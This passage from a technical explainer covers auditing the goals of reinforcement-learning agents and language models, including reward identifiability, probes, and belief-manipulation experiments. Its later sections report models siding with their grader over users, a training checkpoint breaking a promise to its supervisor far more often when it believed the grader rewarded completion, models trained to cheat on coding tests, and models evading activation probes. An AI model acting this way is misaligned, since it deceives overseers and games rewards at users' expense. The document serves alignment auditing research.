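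An auditor can turn values into rewards with the rearranged Bellman equation from earlier, r(s) = V(s) − γE[V(s')]. The average over next states has to use the agent's own probabilities, because its value estimate depends on them. Suppose an agent in the four-state world wrongly thinks B always leads to Goal, so it estimates V(B) as 0.9. An auditor who uses the true probability of 0.8 calculates 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.18 and wrongly concludes that the agent finds B rewarding in itself. Using the agent's own probability of 1 gives the correct reward, 0.

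Looking at the other states would not expose the mistake. An agent with accurate beliefs that really does assign a reward of 0.18 to B has the same value in every state:

| Agent | Believed chance of Goal from B | Reward at B | V(A) | V(B) | V(Goal) | V(Pit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Accurate, but likes B | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

An experiment could tell the two agents apart. If someone blocks the path to Goal in plain view, so that both agents expect to end up in Pit, the estimate at B should fall to 0 for the overconfident agent and to 0.18 for the accurate one. Their TD errors on reaching Goal also differ, at 0 for the overconfident agent and +0.18 for the accurate one.

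P-learning can recover an agent's beliefs about its environment from its Q-values, but it needs as input the rewards that the auditor is trying to find.

### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Even with the agent's beliefs known, its behaviour is compatible with many rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a large family of them. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a *potential*, and add the following amount to the reward for each step from s to s':

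γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

This is *potential-based shaping*. The potential must be zero once the episode ends, which in the four-state world is after the agent has received the reward from Goal or Pit.

Over a whole run, almost all the additions cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent can't change its starting state. Every course of action therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. The value of each state changes from V(s) to V(s) − Φ(s). Klassen (2016) notes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that this holds for any policy.

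Developers use shaping to guide an agent towards a distant reward, but bonuses that aren't based on a potential can backfire. Klassen describes a 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle earned a bonus for heading towards its destination but received no penalty for heading away, so it rode in circles. With a potential, the agent would have lost as much reward moving away from the destination as it gained moving towards it.

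The table shows the values of the usual policy under three rewards for the four-state world:

| Potential | V(A) | V(B) | V(Goal) | V(Pit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere (the original reward) | 0.648 | 0.72 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal to the original value of each state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 in Pit, zero elsewhere | 0.648 | 0.72 | 1 | 2 |

At B, the careful path beats the hasty one by 0.27 under all three rewards, so the agent behaves identically. In the second row, the reward for each step equals the original TD error, and these errors average to zero. This agent pursues Goal as competently as the first, but its expected return never varies, so a value probe would have no variation to detect. In the third row, Pit has the highest value, although the agent avoids it. Pit now gives a reward of 2, but the step from B into Pit gives a reward of −1.8, which exactly cancels the discounted gain.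 An observer who ranked states by value would wrongly conclude that the agent is trying to reach Pit.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive number, can alter the best policy in some environment. Watching the agent learn may not reveal whether its reward was shaped. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with a shaped reward makes the same updates as a learner with the original reward whose initial Q-values include the potential. For a broad class of policies, the two learners' behaviour is indistinguishable at every stage of training.

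### Evidence that narrows the choice

In theory, a value estimate supplies the information about reward that behaviour leaves out. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied soft-optimal agents, which earn the entropy bonus described in the first section. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy's probabilities add up to 1 in each state, so they fix only n(k − 1) numbers and leave one free per state. Cao and colleagues proved that the free numbers are the state values, and that the policy is consistent with any choice of them. Given these values, only one reward fits, and it can be calculated from the relation between reward, value and log-probability in the first section by averaging over the possible next states. This result is the best theoretical argument for looking inside the agent, but it assumes that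 the agent is soft-optimal and that the observer knows its discount, its temperature and its beliefs about what each action leads to.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what other kinds of evidence leave open in a known environment, even with unlimited data:

| Evidence | What it leaves open about the reward |
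|---|---|
| The best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| A soft-optimal policy | Shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible results |
| Action values | Moving reward between an action's possible results |
| The exact return of every complete run | Shaping with zero potential in the starting states, and rewards on steps that no run can reach |
| Noisy comparisons between all pieces of runs | Rewards on steps that can't happen |

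The last row assumes that the person comparing two pieces makes more mistakes when the pieces' returns are close, and that the error rate follows a precise mathematical pattern. The error rate then shows how large the difference in returns is. Noisy comparisons are therefore more informative than perfect ones, which show only which return is higher.

Action values rule out shaping, but agents with the same action values can still have rewards that differ in ways that matter. Suppose the reward can depend on where a step leads. One agent gets 0.9 for stepping from B to Goal and nothing for stepping to Pit. Another gets 0.72 for taking the careful path, wherever it ends. Both agents give the careful path an action value of 0.72. If the path decays until it succeeds 30% of the time, and both agents know this, the first agent's action value falls to 0.27 and the second's stays at 0.72. Skalse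 and colleagues proved that wherever the transitions change, a reward inferred from the old action values can be arbitrarily wrong. This problem doesn't arise if the reward depends only on the current state and action.

Observing agents under different conditions while their goals stay the same also helps. For example, consider two soft-optimal agents with a temperature of 0.1, one with the first reward in the shaping table and the other with the third. At a discount of 0.9, both take the careful path 93.7% of the time. If the discount changes to 0.5 and their rewards stay the same, the agent with the first reward takes it 82% of the time and the agent with the third takes it 98%, because the loss and the gain from falling into Pit no longer cancel.

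Cao and colleagues proved that two soft-optimal policies for the same reward determine it up to a constant, provided that their discounts or environments differ enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition on the two environments. These theorems require the agent to act well in both environments. A trained network may misjudge a changed environment, and then the observer again has to separate the network's goals from its beliefs.

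### A test where the labels and the goal come apart

Supervised probes avoid these ambiguities only because their labels are based on an assumed reward, so they find whatever predicts that reward, even when the agent is pursuing something else.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions the well-known example of an agent that learned to run to the right through a game level instead of collecting the coin that earned the reward. If the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, closeness to the coin and closeness to the end predict the same return. A probe trained on those levels could therefore predict return very well whichever of the two the agent is pursuing.

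A fair test would use two agents, one trained with the coin always at the right-hand end and the other with the coin in random places. Researchers would fit a probe to each agent on the ordinary levels, using the coin reward as the label, then freeze the probes and run both agents through levels where the coin lies near the start. If the readings follow each agent's goal, they should peak at the right-hand end for the first agent and at the coin for the second. If both peak in the same place, the probes are detecting what is in the scene rather than the agent's goal.

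Refitting the probes on the new levels would spoil the test, because both networks receive an image that contains the coin, and a probe trained on coin labels could probably learn to locate it in either one. In this game, watching the first agent run past the coin already reveals its goal. The test is meant to check the probe before anyone relies on it in settings where it is hard to set up a situation that reveals the agent's goal.

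### Comparing an agent's beliefs, values and actions

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate a language model's beliefs and values separately and check whether its actions fit them. The model, gpt-oss-20b, moved through a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text. It had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. The team recorded 3,194 decisions. For each one, they also forced the model to choose an action before reasoning.

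They estimated beliefs with probes for the model's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. To estimate values, they averaged the activations for each state s into a list of features φ(s), defined its value as g(s) = θ·φ(s), and chose the weights θ so that the following rule predicted the model's actions as well as possible:

probability of action a ∝ exp(g(state that a leads to))

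They call this one-step inverse reinforcement learning because it compares actions only by the next state. The fitted value of a cell therefore reflects both how good the cell itself is and what the model can reach from it. As with a soft-optimal policy, only the differences between values are meaningful.

The *belief-action gap* is the expected value that the model loses by not taking the best action given its decoded beliefs. Suppose the probes give a 60% chance that the model is in one cell and a 40% chance that it is in another. Moving left leads to a value of 1 from the first cell and 0 from the second, and moving right does the reverse. Moving left therefore has an expected value of 0.6 and moving right has 0.4, so a model that moves right has a gap of 0.2. Knowing its exact cell would raise the best expected value from 0.6 to 1, so that knowledge is worth 0.4.

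| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Key status decoded correctly, new states | 100% | 89.5% |
| Exact position decoded correctly, new states | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Actions predicted by the fitted values, new states | 29.2% | 45.2% |
| Belief-action gap, all decisions | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the exact state, all decisions | 0.214 | 0.314 |

After reasoning, the model's actions were more consistent with its estimated beliefs and values, even though the probes recovered its position less precisely. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning doesn't improve consistency simply by making the model's representation of its position more precise.

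The gap is hard to interpret, though, because the fitted values predict fewer than half of the actions on new states, even though there are only four to choose from. If the fitted values are wrong, the gap will be large even for a model that acts perfectly on its real values. The smaller gap after reasoning may therefore mean the one-step model fits those actions better. Okcu and colleagues say their measurements don't identify the cause of a failure and the fitted values aren't the model's "true value function".

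In a control experiment directly relevant to supervised probes, they used a separate grid with four rooms. They fitted the values to the agent's own actions and then, with the same activations, to the actions of a planner that always takes a shortest path. Test accuracy was 45.4% for the agent's actions and 96.0% for the planner's. Part of the difference arises because an agent that sometimes chooses at random is harder to predict. But the experiment shows that activations can support an excellent value function for the designers' task even when the agent's behaviour follows it poorly. An auditor with only the planner's labels would think the agent's values were nearly perfect.

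Information about the state also did not always control behaviour. Okcu and colleagues examined three decisions in which the model walked into a wall. When they asked it separately about the same grid, it correctly answered each time that the way was blocked.

Editing the model's reasoning had a much larger effect than editing its activations. The team added a sentence to the reasoning saying that the model's second choice was correct. That choice then became the model's first in every case where the model had given its eventual action a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. Steering the activations towards a chosen action succeeded 3.6% of the time, the same as steering in a random direction. Other layers or edits might work better, but the result is a reason for auditors to test whether a decoded direction affects choices before treating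 it as a motive.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues changed a model's beliefs and observed what it did, rather than trying to subtract its beliefs from its values. They wanted to know whether models trained by reinforcement learning act on what they think their grader, the automated process that scores them, will reward. A model that serves its users and one that serves its grader behave alike as long as the grader rewards what users want.

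The method has three steps:

1. Write thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one style of code and the users prefer the opposite. Write a matching set with the preferences swapped.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set. The documents describe what each party prefers and never show a model acting on it.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often they use each style.

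If both copies follow the style that their own documents attribute to the grader, the model sides with the grader. The documents must give the two parties conflicting preferences, because in early trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that the others shared it. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style, reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style.

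The team fine-tuned the models because a prompt that states the preferences can look like a test. In some examples, a model chose the users' style because it predicted that graders would reward this, or it treated the grader's stated preference as a trap.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader when the two conflicted. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model already favouring the grader.

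They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, rose during training. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader showed little change, so the later checkpoints weren't just more responsive to the documents in general.

Another experiment was about honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise.

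| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards completing the task | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before fine-tuning as in the 87% condition. Fine-tuning therefore mainly made it honest when it believed that the grader wanted honesty and OpenAI's leadership did not. This is strong evidence that its honesty in this task depended on its beliefs about the grader.

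Two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests also sided with the grader more than the original models did. In one style comparison, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

The method measures whose preferences a model follows, but it does not identify the model's final goal. A model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to avoid being retrained would give the same result. A negative result is also ambiguous, because models sometimes failed to recall the documents during a task. The evidence of a rise during training comes from a single run, and the tasks were mostly short.

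### Value directions as an audit of goals

Value directions could supply the information about value that behaviour leaves out and, unlike questioning the model, they don't depend on honest answers. Højmark and colleagues found that the early and late o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but aimed their final action at the grader in 39–42%, so reading the stated reasoning would probably miss some cases.

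Some evidence also suggests that internal signals reflect what training has made a model pursue. Jiang and colleagues found that value-axis readings shifted after preference training, and Højmark and colleagues cite related findings by Anthropic. A monitor on the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned one. Steering Claude Fable 5 against its representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. The grader may be a more promising target for probes than value, because researchers can describe it without knowing the model's goal.

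The case against inferring an agent's goals from its value estimate is currently stronger. In the preference experiment, the models' choices revealed the trained word far more reliably than the value axis did. The axis seems to measure a model's confidence in a course of action, which it can have whatever its goal. Other models have learned to evade activation probes, so reading activations won't necessarily expose deception.

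Self-reports can be accurate, but they have different weaknesses. On 15 grid states, gpt-oss-20b reported correctly whether each neighbouring cell was a wall, while probes on its activations were right between 73% and 100% of the time, depending on the direction. But a model that has no reason to misreport a wall may still have a strong reason to misreport a goal. Questioning a model can also elicit information that it didn't use when it acted.

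Behavioural tests that change a model's beliefs are therefore the best of the three for auditing goals, provided that the tests cover the situations of interest. Auditors could still use value directions to choose which tests to run. Højmark and colleagues' three trained models would be useful for checking the directions, because each model's goal is known. In the model trained to please users, for example, a direction found without reward labels should give higher readings to code in the style that users prefer, and the readings should reverse when the documents describe users as preferring the other style. If the readings were higher for the same style in all three models, the direction would be tracking something other than the models' goals.
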